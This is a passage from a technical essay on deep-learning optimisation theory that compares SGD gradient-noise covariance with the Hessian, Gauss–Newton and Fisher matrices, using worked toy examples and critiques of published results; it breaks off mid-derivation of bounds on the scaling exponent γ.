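If ε varies, C gives relatively more weight to the hard examples than the Gauss–Newton matrix does. Suppose two hard examples with ε = 0.1 have gradients pointing in opposite directions along one axis, and twenty easy examples with ε = 0.01 have gradients along a perpendicular axis, ten in each direction. All the margin gradients d have length 1, so the gradients cancel and the full gradient is zero. The curvature weight is 0.18 along the hard axis and 0.198 along the easy one, but the noise weights are 0.02 and 0.002. The easy axis is slightly more curved and has a tenth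 of the noise. In this example, C and the Gauss–Newton matrix share both eigenvectors, but the leading one differs.

If the hard and easy axes are not perpendicular, the eigenvectors of C and H also differ. When the axes are 45 degrees apart, the leading eigenvectors are about 21 degrees apart. The difference might be smaller in real networks, since it depends on how the hard examples' directions relate to the easy ones'. But the loss function does not guarantee that C and H share eigenvectors.

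The calculation also tests Wei and Schwab's defence of the classical result. They start from the identity H = empirical Fisher − average of (∇²q)/q and argue that the last term is probably small, because only it can produce negative eigenvalues and those of trained networks are tiny. They note that this inference holds unless the term is "extremely asymmetrical", which it is in the two-class case. If the margin is linear in the weights, the term adds ε(1 − 2ε) ddᵀ to H, which is positive whenever ε is below one half. At ε = 0.01, the term they drop contributes 0.0098 of the total coefficient of 0.0099, or 99% of the curvature.

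Kunstner and colleagues explain why, in general, the leftover term need not shrink as the fit improves. The identity is also formally a Gauss–Newton split, but it separates the loss at the probability q of the correct class instead of at the scores. The leftover term is therefore multiplied by the slope of −ln q, which is −1/q and never reaches zero.

Wei and Schwab used label smoothing in their experiments, but this doesn't make the argument valid. With smoothed targets, the network can reach an interpolating minimum at finite weights, where C is zero but F is not.

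### More than two classes

If the network gives an example's correct class probability 1 − ε, then for any number of classes, the example's noise in any direction, measured by its squared gradient, is at most ε/(1 − ε) times its Gauss–Newton curvature in that direction. A small step in that direction changes each class's score at some rate. The curvature is the variance of these rates when the class is drawn at random from the network's predictions. The squared gradient is δ², where δ is the gap between the correct class's rate and the mean rate. Deviations from the mean average to zero, so the wrong classes' rates must on average lie (1 − ε)δ/ε from the mean, on the opposite side from the correct class's rate. The variance is therefore at least δ²(1 − ε)/ε.

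Equality holds only in directions that change all the wrong classes' scores at the same rate. An example adds curvature but no noise along a direction that only changes how the network divides probability among the wrong classes. So with more than two classes, equal ε no longer guarantees that the noise is proportional to the Hessian. Examples of other classes may add the missing noise, depending on the data and the network.

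The inequality preserves a weak form of alignment. Any direction in which F has no curvature also has no gradient noise. If every training example has ε below one half, the noise variance at batch size one can't exceed the Gauss–Newton curvature in any direction.

Thomas and colleagues bound the squared distance between the uncentred gradient covariance and H by a constant times the χ² divergence, which measures how far the model's label probabilities are from the data's. With fixed labels, each example contributes ε/(1 − ε) to this divergence, the same factor as above. The bound can be much looser than one would expect from the training loss. Suppose one of 10,000 examples is confidently misclassified, with ε = 0.999, and the rest have ε = 0.01. The misclassified example raises the average loss by about 7% but makes the divergence about eleven times as large. The bound also limits only the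 absolute distance between the matrices, which can fall just because both are shrinking.

### What defenders can still say

The classical result holds for a calibrated model, one whose predicted probabilities match the label frequencies. Suppose a two-class model gives probability 0.9 to its preferred class on many similar inputs, and 10% of those inputs are labelled as the other class. The average noise weight is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09, which equals the curvature weight. Nine tenths of the noise comes from the 10% of examples that the model gets wrong. At zero training error there are no such examples, and the noise weight falls to 0.01. The classical argument probably still works for models trained on noisy labels they have not memorised, but it fails once they memorise them.

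This may explain the strongest evidence for the classical result. Xie and colleagues compared C with H/B for a three-layer fully connected network on MNIST and found a Pearson correlation of up to 0.999. On Avila, a dataset for identifying the scribes of a medieval Bible, they report C ≈ 1.004 H/B. If ε were 0.01 on every example, the factor would be about a hundred times smaller, so the Avila network had probably not memorised its training set. Their other experiments on Avila used networks with only ten hidden neurons, which might be too small to memorise it.

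The MNIST result is weaker evidence for the factor 1/B, because a Pearson correlation stays the same if all of C is multiplied by a constant. The comparison in the Hessian eigenbasis also leaves out the off-diagonal entries of C, because it includes only entries where H is between 0.0001 and 0.5, and H is diagonal in its own eigenbasis. Xie and colleagues also found an approximate match in untrained networks, possibly because an untrained network's predictions contain almost no information about the labels, so the training labels look much like random draws from the predicted distributions.

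A weaker claim is that C is proportional to F with a factor that changes during training. *Flatness After All?* (2025) says the matrices are not equal in general but relies on the approximation C ≈ αF, with a different α at each step. The two-class calculation supports this approximation when ε varies little between examples, and predicts that α falls with the loss.

The evidence for this comes from Thomas and colleagues, who trained five architectures on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers) for 750,000 steps. They shrank the images to 7 × 7 greyscale pixels so they could compute H, F and the gradient covariance exactly. The three matrices quickly reached a high cosine similarity with one another. H and F were also close in scale, but the gradient covariance was larger than both.

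By the inequality above, this can't happen on a training set where the model gives every correct class more than half the probability. The main text doesn't specify which data the comparison used, but the larger gradient covariance suggests held-out examples or imperfectly fitted training sets. Confidently wrong predictions would then contribute a lot of noise and little curvature. In a separate comparison on training data, F and the gradient covariance eventually coincided for some models but differed substantially for others, even at low training loss. I therefore put less weight on the cosine similarities as evidence about fitted classifiers.

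### The residual part does not fade away

The residual part of H, which the comparison so far has left out, is a second source of mismatch between C and H. In the two-class case, each example adds −ε∇²m to it. This term shrinks in proportion to ε, as the Gauss–Newton part does for small ε, so a better fit makes both parts smaller without making the residual part negligible relative to the Gauss–Newton part.

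Kunstner and colleagues prove that the absolute gap between H and the Gauss–Newton matrix shrinks with the prediction errors and is zero if the model fits the data perfectly. Under squared error, the Gauss–Newton matrix keeps its size as the errors vanish, so the gap also becomes small relative to the matrix. Under cross-entropy, the matrix vanishes too, so this result does not guarantee a small relative gap.

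For example, a network with two weights and margin m = w₁w₂ has a margin of 2.20 at ε = 0.1. When the weights are equal, the Gauss–Newton curvature is 0.40 along the direction in which both weights grow together and zero along the perpendicular direction, in which one grows as the other shrinks. The residual part subtracts 0.1 from the first curvature and adds 0.1 to the second, so H has curvatures of 0.30 and 0.10. The gradient has no component along the second direction, so H has curvature there without any gradient noise.

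At ε = 0.01 the margin is 4.60, the Gauss–Newton curvature is 0.091, and the residual part contributes ∓0.01. The tenfold drop in ε has reduced the residual part only from about 25% of the Gauss–Newton curvature to 11%. This slow decline is typical of ReLU networks without biases (ReLU units pass on positive inputs and replace negative ones with zero). If such a network improves its fit by scaling up all its weights, the ratio of the residual part to the Gauss–Newton part falls roughly as one over the margin, and the margin grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε.

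### Inside a single ReLU layer

The residual part is zero almost everywhere if the Hessian covers the weights of only one layer of a ReLU network. With the other layers fixed, the inputs to the layer's units are linear in its weights. Each later ReLU unit either passes its input on or outputs zero, and a small enough change in the weights doesn't switch any unit between these states unless its input is exactly zero. The scores are therefore linear in the layer's weights within each region where the on/off pattern stays the same, so their second derivatives are zero there. The boundaries between these regions have zero volume.

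In the two-weight example, m is linear in w₁ when w₂ is fixed. The residual part consists only of the off-diagonal entry −ε, which couples the two weights. Similarly, the residual part of a ReLU network's full Hessian lies entirely in the blocks that couple different layers.

The networks of Zhang and colleagues meet these conditions. Their ReLU units and the max pooling in the CNNs are piecewise linear, and none of the networks has batch normalisation. In their cross-entropy experiments on single layers, H therefore equals F exactly at almost any weights, including early in training. Any departure from proportionality in these measurements, including the reported exponents above 1, comes from C, through the fixed training labels and the ggᵀ term, and not from a difference between H and F.

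Their bounds on the exponent γ assume that the per-sample Hessians have no negative eigenvalues, which they justify by local convexity near a minimum. They found that γ stays within the bounds well before convergence, and they suggest that this reflects an intrinsic property of SGD. For cross-entropy, a simpler partial explanation is that each per-sample Hessian in a single ReLU layer equals its Gauss–Newton part, which never has negative eigenvalues, so the assumption holds throughout training.

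A single-layer measurement can't show how large the residual part is in the full network. In a ReLU network without batch normalisation, the trace can't either, because the residual part's diagonal entries are zero at almost any weights, and H and F therefore have the same trace. Thomas and colleagues compared the scales of H and F by the ratio of their traces, so for any such networks in their experiments, the close match in scale is not evidence that the residual part is small. The high cosine similarity they found between H and F is better evidence, because the cosine also depends on the off-diagonal entries.

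The result depends on the architecture. With a smooth activation function such as tanh, the scores are nonlinear in the weights of the earlier layers, so the residual part is no longer zero. It is still zero for the last layer, because the scores are always linear in that layer's weights. In a Transformer, the query and key matrices act through a softmax inside the network, so their Hessian blocks generally have a residual part even if all the other units are ReLUs.

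Even in a ReLU layer, the computed Hessian describes the loss only in an infinitesimal neighbourhood of the weights. A step of ordinary size can switch some units on or off, and the slope of the loss jumps when a unit switches. Automatic differentiation leaves out these jumps, so the curvature over a whole SGD step can differ from the computed Hessian.

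## Squared-error training: noise that scales with the loss

Under squared error, unlike under cross-entropy, the gradient noise can vanish without the curvature shrinking. The ratio of noise to curvature is roughly twice the loss divided by the batch size, which is nearly exact for some linear models but only approximate for networks.

### The same outer products with different weights

Take a network with a single output f(x; w). Let rᵢ = f(xᵢ; w) − yᵢ be the residual on example i, the gap between output and target, and let L be half the mean squared residual. Let uᵢ be the gradient of the output on example i with respect to the weights. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss on that example is rᵢuᵢ, so

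C = (1/B) [ (1/N) Σᵢ rᵢ²uᵢuᵢᵀ − ggᵀ ].

Differentiating the loss twice gives

H = (1/N) Σᵢ uᵢuᵢᵀ + (1/N) Σᵢ rᵢ∇²f(xᵢ; w).

The first average in H is the Gauss–Newton matrix, G. At an interpolating minimum every residual is zero, so H = G. Apart from its ggᵀ term, C averages the same outer products as G, but it weights each example by its squared residual and divides by B.

The average of a product is the product of the averages plus a covariance. The first term in the formula for C therefore equals 2L·G plus the covariance, across examples, between rᵢ² and the entries of uᵢuᵢᵀ. If the squared residuals are uncorrelated with those entries, and ggᵀ is negligible, then near an interpolating minimum

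C ≈ (2L/B) G ≈ (2L/B) H.

The factor has units of loss, consistent with the dimensional argument. With L = 0.005 and B = 100, C is about 0.0001 times H. Halving the loss halves the noise in every direction. The earlier linear regression example is a special case.

This condition can easily fail. Suppose a linear model has two weights and four training examples. Two examples have output gradient (2, 0), the other two have output gradient (0, 1), and the residuals within each pair are equal in size and opposite in sign. The full gradient is then zero, and H = G = diag(2, 0.5). The table gives the noise at batch size one for two sets of residuals with the same loss.

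| Residuals on the steep pair | Residuals on the flat pair | L | 2L·H | Actual C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.10 | ±0.10 | 0.005 | diag(0.02, 0.005) | diag(0.02, 0.005) |
| ±0.02 | ±0.14 | 0.005 | diag(0.02, 0.005) | diag(0.0008, 0.0098) |

In the second row, the flatter direction has twelve times as much noise as the steeper one. Training can create this kind of correlation. In a linear model, gradient descent removes errors fastest along the most curved directions, so the remaining residuals may belong mostly to examples whose gradients lie along flatter directions.

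### Early tests of the loss factor

Mori, Ziyin and colleagues (2021), in *Power-law escape rate of SGD*, derived the rule in the form C(w) ≈ (2L(w)/B) H(w*), where L(w) is the loss at the current weights and H(w*) is the Hessian at a nearby minimum w*. Within one valley, the noise therefore keeps its shape and only its strength changes.

Their derivation needs several approximations besides decoupling, their term for the missing correlation. They drop ggᵀ, treat G as constant throughout the valley, and drop the second-derivative part of H because it doesn't contribute to the outlier eigenvalues. Dropping that part of H makes the formula less reliable in the bulk. They expect decoupling to hold in large networks, where output gradients behave like random vectors.

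A test of decoupling used 10,000 MNIST digits and an MLP that classified them as even or odd. It compared the eigenvalues of the residual-weighted matrix with those of its decoupled version at initialisation, after 50 epochs and after 500 epochs. The two histograms agreed except for extremely small eigenvalues, but comparing eigenvalues can't detect a difference in eigenvectors.

They also tracked the total noise variance in an MLP on Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and a CNN on CIFAR-10, both with ten outputs. The variance was roughly proportional to the loss late in training but not early on. They attribute the early mismatch to changes in the size of the output gradients. This is good evidence that the noise scales with L, but it doesn't test the direction of the noise. It also doesn't test the factor of 2, because they rescaled the noise curves to compare them with the loss.

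With cross-entropy, the noise in the same architectures was proportional to L at an intermediate stage and to L² once the loss was small. Mori and colleagues did not explain the second result, but the two-class calculation probably does, since the loss there is about ε and the squared gradient is proportional to ε². The intermediate stage fits their rough argument that a few badly fitted examples contribute most of both the loss and the noise.

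*Negligible in Size, Significant in Effect* (2026), a paper on large language models, still lists the approximation as a refined noise model for squared loss near interpolation.

### Minima with and without remaining loss

Ziyin, Liu and colleagues (2021) argued in *Strength of Minibatch Noise in SGD* that different kinds of minimum need different noise formulas. At a minimum with zero loss, the noise covariance C vanishes but the Hessian H generally doesn't, so C can't equal H/B or any other fixed nonzero multiple of H there.

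At a minimum where some loss remains, their result is C = (2L/B)H plus smaller corrections, so the noise doesn't vanish. Weight decay, which penalises the squared size of the weights, changes the formula again. At the penalised minimum, the gradient g of the data loss balances the penalty's gradient, so g is not zero. The ggᵀ term therefore remains and reduces the noise along the weight vector.

Linear regression with noisy labels connects the two cases. Suppose the label noise has variance σ², and there are N examples and D weights, both large. When N exceeds D, the best fit leaves some training loss, and the noise covariance at the minimum is (σ²/B)(1 − D/N)H. With 10,000 examples and 5,000 weights, the coefficient of H is σ²/(2B). With 10,000 weights or more, the model fits even the noisy labels exactly, so label errors no longer produce minibatch noise at the minimum.

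The general formula of Ziyin and colleagues relies on the strong assumption that every example's loss is close to the average loss. Wu and colleagues report that uniform fitting errors never occurred in their experiments. Ziyin and colleagues note that decoupling can replace this assumption, but their exact calculation for linear regression shows that both assumptions introduce error. Near a zero-loss minimum, the general formula gives (2L/B)H minus the average of ggᵀ/B, whereas the exact calculation adds that term. The sign differs because, in linear regression, residuals are larger on examples whose gradients have a larger component along the displacement from the minimum. The term is small if many directions contribute to the loss and large if one direction dominates.

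### The loss-scaled alignment factor

Because the full proportionality is hard to justify, Wu and colleagues proved a weaker property. They measure alignment by the factor

B·tr(CG) / (2L‖G‖²),

which equals 1 if C = (2L/B)G. It is the product of two quantities. The first is the cosine between C and G, treated as long vectors of entries, and the second is the size of C relative to the size that the approximation predicts. In the second row of the table above, the cosine is 0.32 and the relative size is 0.48, so the factor is 0.15.

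The factor has a lower bound that requires no assumption about the residuals. Let χᵢ = uᵢᵀGuᵢ, the squared length of an output gradient with each direction weighted by its curvature. The plain average of χᵢ over the examples is ‖G‖². If we ignore ggᵀ, the factor is the average of χᵢ weighted by the squared residuals, divided by the plain average. A weighted average can't be lower than its smallest entry, so the factor is at least the smallest χᵢ divided by the plain average. In the example, χ is 8 for the steep pair and 0.5 for the flat pair, so the bound is 0.12, slightly below the actual 0.15. If all the χᵢ are equal, the factor is 1.

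This explains why uniform gradient norms matter, but the factor guarantees little about how the noise is spread across directions. If the output gradients in the example are changed to (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the residuals stay at ±0.02 and ±0.14, all the χᵢ are equal and the factor is 1. The two directions are equally curved, yet one has 49 times as much noise as the other. A factor near 1 means that the noise has the predicted effect on the loss in one step, and Wu and colleagues need this for their analysis of which minima are stable under SGD.

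They proved a lower bound in two cases. The first is a model whose output is a linear function of the input, however the weights enter it. For example, a deep network without activation functions multiplies several weight matrices together, so its loss is non-convex in the weights although its output is linear in the input. With Gaussian inputs, noiseless labels and an unlimited supply of fresh samples,

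BC = 2L·G + ggᵀ

at any weights, so the factor is at least 1 regardless of the number of weights.

The second case is a random-feature model, in which a layer of ReLU units keeps its random initial weights and only the output layer trains. The factor is at least of order 1/d when the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions, again independently of the number of weights. The proof requires on the order of d⁵ examples and at least as many features as examples. For images with 784 pixels, d⁵ is about 3 × 10¹⁴, so the theorem can't apply to a dataset like MNIST.

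The evidence for nonlinear networks is experimental. Wu and colleagues found cosines close to 1 throughout training for an MLP and a small CNN on 1,000 MNIST digits relabelled into two groups. The CNN's factor fell only from about 1.05 to 1.0 as they made the network more than a hundred times larger. The smallest χᵢ also stayed well above zero relative to the mean, as the proof requires.

Larger networks gave lower values. Wu and colleagues trained VGG networks (plain deep CNNs) and ResNets on all ten classes of CIFAR-10 until the loss fell below 0.0001. The factor was about 0.1 for the 16-layer VGG and about 0.01 for the ResNets. When they trained on only two of the classes, it was about 0.1 for all the networks, and the VGG cosines were close to 1. The noise in those two-class VGG networks therefore had nearly the predicted shape but about a tenth of the predicted size. Each estimate used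 only 50 examples, so I trust the order of magnitude more than the exact values.

### Alignment in each direction

*A Theoretical Analysis of Noise Geometry in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Wang and Wu, 2023) describes the full matrix approximation C ≈ (2L/B)G as "neither theoretically justified nor empirically verified". Wang and Wu instead ask whether the noise variance along a direction v is close to (2L/B)vᵀGv.

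The formula for Gaussian inputs already gives an answer when samples are unlimited. The extra term (gᵀv)² is never negative and never exceeds 2L·vᵀGv, so the noise variance is between one and two times the predicted value in every direction. This is much stronger than a bound on the alignment factor, but it still doesn't give shared eigenvectors. Suppose H = diag(4, 1) and the weights are displaced from the minimum by (0.05, 0.1). Then 2L = 0.02 and g = (0.2, 0.1), which gives, at batch size one,

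C = [[0.12, 0.02], [0.02, 0.03]].

The variance along each Hessian eigenvector is exactly 0.03 times the curvature, so a plot of variance against curvature would be a straight line through the origin. But the noise along the two eigenvectors has a correlation of 0.33, and the leading eigenvectors of C and H are 12 degrees apart.

Wang and Wu extended the directional result to finite training sets, again for outputs that are linear in Gaussian inputs. If N is at least of order d², up to logarithmic factors, the bounds hold for all weights and all directions at once. For a plain linear model and a fixed list of directions, order d log d examples are enough. They give an upper limit of about 2 for the ratio, but it should be 3 because they define the ratio with the uncentred matrix, which still contains ggᵀ. This doesn't change their conclusion. With one standard normal input x and a weight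 error δ, the uncentred matrix is δ² times the average of x⁴, or 3δ², while 2L·G is δ², so the ratio is 3. The centred variance is 2δ², which gives a ratio of 2.

Their only theorem for nonlinear networks concerns the alignment factor, not individual directions. It covers two-layer networks with fixed output weights and an activation function whose slope always lies between two positive numbers. This includes leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small positive number, but excludes ordinary ReLU, whose slope is zero for negative inputs. For leaky ReLU with slopes of 0.1 and 1, the stated bounds allow a factor between about 0.01 and 100. The inequalities in the proof seem to support only bounds that use the fourth power of the slope ratio, which would widen the range to between 0.0001 and 10,000.

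Wang and Wu found that noise was roughly proportional to curvature along the eigenvectors of G in a small CNN and an MLP on two CIFAR-10 classes, but the weights were random draws from a normal distribution, so this is not evidence about fitted classifiers. They also trained a 38-layer ResNet and a 13-layer VGG on the same two classes until the loss was below 0.0001. In these networks the noise still followed the curvature, but the ratio between the two was much larger than in the small networks. Wang and Wu normalised both quantities by their totals, so this test checks only how the noise is distributed over directions, not its predicted size.

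The directional bound also appears in *When and How SignSGD Outperforms SGD*, as a theorem about kernel regression, a linear model on fixed features. The features are Gaussian, the labels have random noise of variance σ², and each minibatch consists of B fresh samples. Let E be the excess risk, the part of the average loss that a better choice of weights could remove. In every direction, the variance of the gradient noise is at least the curvature times (E + σ²)/B, and at most four times that.

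The proof again gives BC = 2L·H + ggᵀ, now with L = E + σ²/2, so the variance is within a factor of two of (2L/B) times the curvature. When label noise dominates, a bound on the fourth moments of the features can replace the Gaussian assumption. But this is the opposite regime from a fitted classifier, because fresh samples always bring new label noise, which keeps the loss from falling below σ²/2 and the gradient noise from vanishing.

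### What carries over to classifiers

| Source | Model | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Output linear in the input | Gaussian inputs, fresh samples, noiseless labels | Alignment factor at least 1 |
| Wu and colleagues | Random ReLU features, trained output layer | Inputs on a sphere, order d⁵ examples | Alignment factor at least of order 1/d |
| Wang and Wu | Output linear in the input | Gaussian inputs, order d² examples | Noise within constant factors of the prediction in every direction |
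| Wang and Wu | Two-layer network, activation slope never near zero | Gaussian inputs of high effective dimension | Alignment factor within limits set by the slopes |
| *When and How SignSGD Outperforms SGD* | Linear on fixed Gaussian features | Fresh samples, noisy labels | Noise within constant factors of the prediction in every direction |

None of these theorems covers a deep ReLU classifier trained on a fixed set of images, but the exact results carry over. For any differentiable network under squared error, C is the residual-weighted average minus ggᵀ/B, and C is zero at an interpolating minimum.

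The linear theorems also extend partly to deep networks. Close to an interpolating minimum, a network's outputs change almost linearly with its weights, so it behaves like a linear model whose features are the output gradients uᵢ. The lower bound that assumes uniform gradient norms then applies if that assumption holds. The directional bounds would also need the output gradients to be roughly Gaussian, and there is no general reason to expect this in a trained classifier.

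In a network with K outputs, each example has K residuals and K output gradients. G sums the outer products of all K gradients, while the noise depends on the sum of the gradients weighted by the residuals. If the residuals are spread evenly over the outputs and uncorrelated with the gradients, the factor in the single-output formula becomes 2L/(KB). With ten classes, the alignment factor would then be 0.1 even if decoupling were perfect. This might explain part of the drop that Wu and colleagues saw on full CIFAR-10, but not the ResNets' 0.01. If the residuals are concentrated on a few outputs, C and G can differ in shape as well as scale.

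Zhang and colleagues used squared error on softmax outputs when they fitted exponents to the relation between noise and curvature, and this loss changes the result again. With two classes, a margin that is linear in the weights, and a probability of 1 − ε on the correct class of every example, the loss is about ε² for small ε. Each example adds about 2ε² to G along its margin gradient, but about 4ε² to H, because the second-derivative part of H is as large as G. The squared gradient is about 4ε⁴. So C is close to (2L/B)G, as the rule predicts, but only about half of (2L/B)H. Better fitting doesn't remove this factor of two, since the residuals and the slope of the softmax shrink together.

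## Per-sample curvature and the superlinear relation

Cross-entropy and squared error needed separate arguments for how C relates to H. Zhang and colleagues propose one formula for both losses, in which C is proportional to the average of the squared per-sample Hessians h_p², while H is the average of h_p. Squaring gives extra weight to the examples with the highest curvature, so noise can increase more than proportionally with curvature across directions.

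The scaling exponent γ measures how fast gradient noise grows with curvature. It is the slope of a straight line fitted to the logarithms of C's diagonal entries against those of H in the Hessian eigenbasis. Noise spread evenly across directions has γ = 0, and noise proportional to H has γ = 1. The common approximations listed in *Negligible in Size, Significant in Effect* are all of these two kinds. With γ = 1.5, a direction with 100 times the curvature of another has 1,000 times the noise variance.

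### Turning a change of example into a change of weights

The derivation starts with two minibatches that each contain the same number of examples from every class. It pairs each example p in one batch with p′, the closest image of the same class in the other. The difference between the two batch gradients is a sum of differences between the gradients of paired examples, and C is half the average outer product of such batch differences.

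The next step replaces the difference in data with a difference in weights. Let W be the weight matrix of a fully connected layer, let a be the vector of activities that p sends into the layer, and let a + Δa be the partner's. The layer computes Wa for p and W(a + Δa) for the partner. With different weights W + ΔW, it would compute the partner's result from p's own activities, provided that ΔW a = WΔa. Many weight changes satisfy this, and the smallest is

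ΔW = (WΔa)aᵀ / ‖a‖².

For example, suppose a unit has weights (2, 1), p has activities (1, 1), and the partner has (1, 2). The unit computes 3 for p and 4 for the partner. Changing the weights to either (2.5, 1.5) or (3, 1) makes it compute 4 for p, but the first change has length 0.71 and the second has length 1.

The rest of the network receives the same numbers in both cases and the two labels agree, so the partner's loss at W is exactly p's loss at W + ΔW. This equivalence, called activity–weight duality, comes from *Activity-weight duality in feed forward neural networks reveals two co-determinants for generalization* (Feng, Zhang and Tu, 2022). It requires that no connection skips the layer, because a skip connection would carry the difference between p and p′ around it.

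Feng and colleagues developed the duality to study generalisation. They paired each test image with the nearest training image of the same class, which let them express the gap between test and training loss as the change in training loss over the equivalent weight shift. In one example with 900 weights, the ten sharpest directions accounted for roughly half of the gap. They also found that the variance of a gradient-like quantity, the loss change divided by the size of the shift, rose with the Hessian eigenvalue over the whole range. They expected the relation not to be exactly proportional because the shifts have finite size, but they did not fit an exponent.

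### From weight changes to squared curvature

The duality holds at every W, so both sides have the same derivative with respect to the weights. Write ℓ_p for the loss on example p, Δw for ΔW as a single vector, and J for the matrix of derivatives of Δw with respect to the weights. J appears because the shift itself depends on W. To first order in the shift,

∇ℓ_p′ − ∇ℓ_p ≈ h_pΔw + Jᵀ∇ℓ_p.

Zhang and colleagues drop the term with J, which leaves only the curvature of p times the shift. They then assume that different pairs contribute uncorrelated differences, which gives

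C ≈ (1/2B) × the average of h_p M_p h_p,

where M_p is the average of ΔwΔwᵀ over p's possible partners. Finally, they assume that the shifts have the same variance σ_w² in every direction and for every example, so

C ≈ (σ_w²/2B) × the average of h_p².

The units now match without an added constant, because σ_w² has units of weight squared and h_p² has units of loss squared over weight to the fourth power.

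Some of these assumptions are stronger than others.

- Every batch must contain the same number of examples per class. Random batches don't, and the variation in class counts adds noise along the differences between class-average gradients, which the derivation leaves out.
- Partners must be one to one. Choosing the nearest image doesn't ensure this, since two examples can have the same nearest image.
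- Differences from separate pairs must be uncorrelated. This is true for random same-class partners. Choosing close partners shrinks each difference but can't change their sum over the batch, so the differences must then be positively correlated overall. A batch of 50 images from ten classes offers only about five candidates per example, which limits the effect, and Zhang and colleagues found that the cross-terms were small late in training.
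- The shifts must have equal variance in all directions. This can't be true of the whole weight space. In a 50-by-50 layer, all the shifts for one example lie in a 50-dimensional subspace of the 2,500 dimensions. But h_p is flat outside that subspace, and in a ten-class ReLU layer it has at most nine curved directions. The variances need to match only there.

The dropped term needs more care. Zhang and colleagues argue that near a minimum the per-sample gradients vanish while the per-sample curvature remains significant. Under cross-entropy the two vanish together, because both shrink roughly in proportion to ε, where 1 − ε is the probability of the correct class. For a ReLU layer without biases, the size of the dropped term relative to the retained one is

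(‖Δa‖/‖a‖) / ((1 − ε)|Δm|),

where Δm is the difference between the partners' margins. For small ε, the ratio hardly depends on ε, so a small gradient alone doesn't make the term negligible.

The margin difference Δm also can't be large, because ε changes by a factor of about e^(−Δm) from one partner to the other, and the derivation approximates this exponential as linear. For activities that differ by 20%, the dropped term is about 40% of the retained one if Δm = 0.5. If Δm = 2, it is only 10%, but the linear approximation gives the partner a negative ε.

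Zhang and colleagues' measurements support the approximation more than this estimate does. Late in training, the retained term contributed far more to the covariance than the terms containing the gradient, both in total and along individual Hessian eigenvectors. The approximation therefore seems to work for the networks they tested, but a small gradient doesn't explain why.

### The simpler expansion around an interpolating minimum

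A more familiar argument also leads to squared per-sample Hessians. If every per-sample gradient is zero at w*, then at nearby weights w* + δ each gradient is approximately h_pδ. The noise covariance is then (1/B) times the average of h_pδδᵀh_p, minus the ggᵀ term. If δ is equally likely to point in any direction and has variance s² along each axis, averaging over δ gives

C ≈ (s²/B) × (the average of h_p² − H²).

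The argument doesn't need pairing or duality, but it does require an interpolating minimum, which cross-entropy with ordinary labels lacks. At other minima, the remaining per-sample gradients may easily outweigh h_pδ when δ is small.

The duality avoids this problem by comparing two examples at the same weights, so the gradient they share cancels. Zhang and colleagues show that, under some additional conditions, the leftover gradient then only has to be small compared with ‖h_p‖‖w‖ rather than ‖h_p‖‖δ‖. This is much easier to satisfy because the weights are usually far larger than their distance from the minimum. The simpler argument also needs δ to be spread evenly. However, *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion* (2026) finds that SGD near a critical point stays confined along sharp directions and keeps spreading along nearly flat ones.

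The formula above can be checked exactly for linear regression on Gaussian features, where *When and How SignSGD Outperforms SGD* gives BC = 2L·H + ggᵀ. Without label noise, 2L = δᵀHδ and g = Hδ, so averaging over δ spread evenly across directions gives BC = s²(tr(H)·H + H²), which agrees with the formula. For H = diag(4, 1), this is proportional to diag(36, 6), so γ = ln 6 / ln 4 = 1.29. In a model with many directions, each eigenvalue is a small part of the trace, so the H² term matters little and γ is close to 1.

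With label noise and δ = 0, C is exactly proportional to H, but the average of h_p² is proportional to diag(52, 7), which would give γ = 1.45. The second-moment formula therefore fails at the true weights of a noisy regression. The duality doesn't cover this case because it requires partners to have the same label. Whether the formula holds therefore depends more on the kind of labels than on the form of the loss.

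### What γ measures in small examples

Suppose each example's Hessian h_p has only one nonzero eigenvalue κ, with unit eigenvector u, so that h_p = κuuᵀ and h_p² = κ²uuᵀ. If every u lies along one of two perpendicular axes, H and the average of h_p² are both diagonal in those axes. The curvature κ of the examples on each axis and their share of the data then determine both matrices.

| Examples on axis 1 | Examples on axis 2 | H | Average of h_p² | γ |
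|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% with κ = 2 | 20% with κ = 2 | diag(1.6, 0.4) | diag(3.2, 0.8) | 1 |
| 67% with κ = 2 | 33% with κ = 1 | diag(1.33, 0.33) | diag(2.67, 0.33) | 1.5 |
| 50% with κ = 4 | 50% with κ = 1 | diag(2, 0.5) | diag(8, 0.5) | 2 |
| 33% with κ = 4 | 67% with κ = 1 | diag(1.33, 0.67) | diag(5.33, 0.67) | 3 |
| 80% with κ = 1 | 20% with κ = 2 | diag(0.8, 0.4) | diag(0.8, 0.8) | 0 |

In the first row, axis 1 is more curved only because more examples lie on it, and the noise is proportional to the curvature. In the third row, it is more curved only because each example on it has higher curvature, and the noise grows with the square of the curvature. In general, γ − 1 is the fraction of the difference in log curvature between the axes that comes from κ, and the rest comes from frequency. For example, γ = 1.4 would mean that κ accounts for 40% of the difference. In the last two rows,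 one axis has the higher κ and the other has the higher frequency, so γ falls outside the range from 1 to 2.

Zhang and colleagues show that γ = 2 also arises if all examples share the eigenvectors of H and differ only in overall curvature. If each h_p is diag(4, 1) multiplied by a random positive number, the average of h_p² is proportional to diag(16, 1). A related toy model treats each minibatch loss as the full loss shifted by a small random amount in weight space, which gives C proportional to H². Zhang and colleagues consider it implausible that examples agree this completely in real networks.

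The matrices need not share eigenvectors when the directions u are not perpendicular. Let half the examples have κ = 3 along the first axis and the other half κ = 1 along a direction 45 degrees away. Then

H = [[1.75, 0.25], [0.25, 0.25]] and the average of h_p² = [[4.75, 0.25], [0.25, 0.25]].

The normalised commutator error is 0.12, and the leading eigenvectors are 6 degrees apart. The noise along the two Hessian eigenvectors has a correlation of 0.41, so the correlation can be substantial even when the commutator error is small. If both halves had κ = 3, the average of h_p² would be exactly 3H and the two matrices would commute, whatever the angle between the directions. So in this setting, the eigenvectors can differ only if κ varies, which is also what allows γ to differ from 1.

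### Why γ should lie between 1 and 2

Zhang and colleagues prove that γ lies between 1 and 2 under certain conditions. Let v be a unit eigenvector of H with eigenvalue λ, and let S be the average of vᵀh_p²v over the examples. If the second-moment formula is right, S is proportional to the noise variance along v.

For each example, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives (vᵀh_pv)² ≤ vᵀh_p²v. The square of an average is also at most the average of the squares, so λ² ≤ S. For the other side, suppose that no h_p has a negative eigenvalue and that κ_max is the largest eigenvalue of any of them. Squaring an eigenvalue then multiplies it by at most κ_max, so S ≤ κ_max λ. Together,

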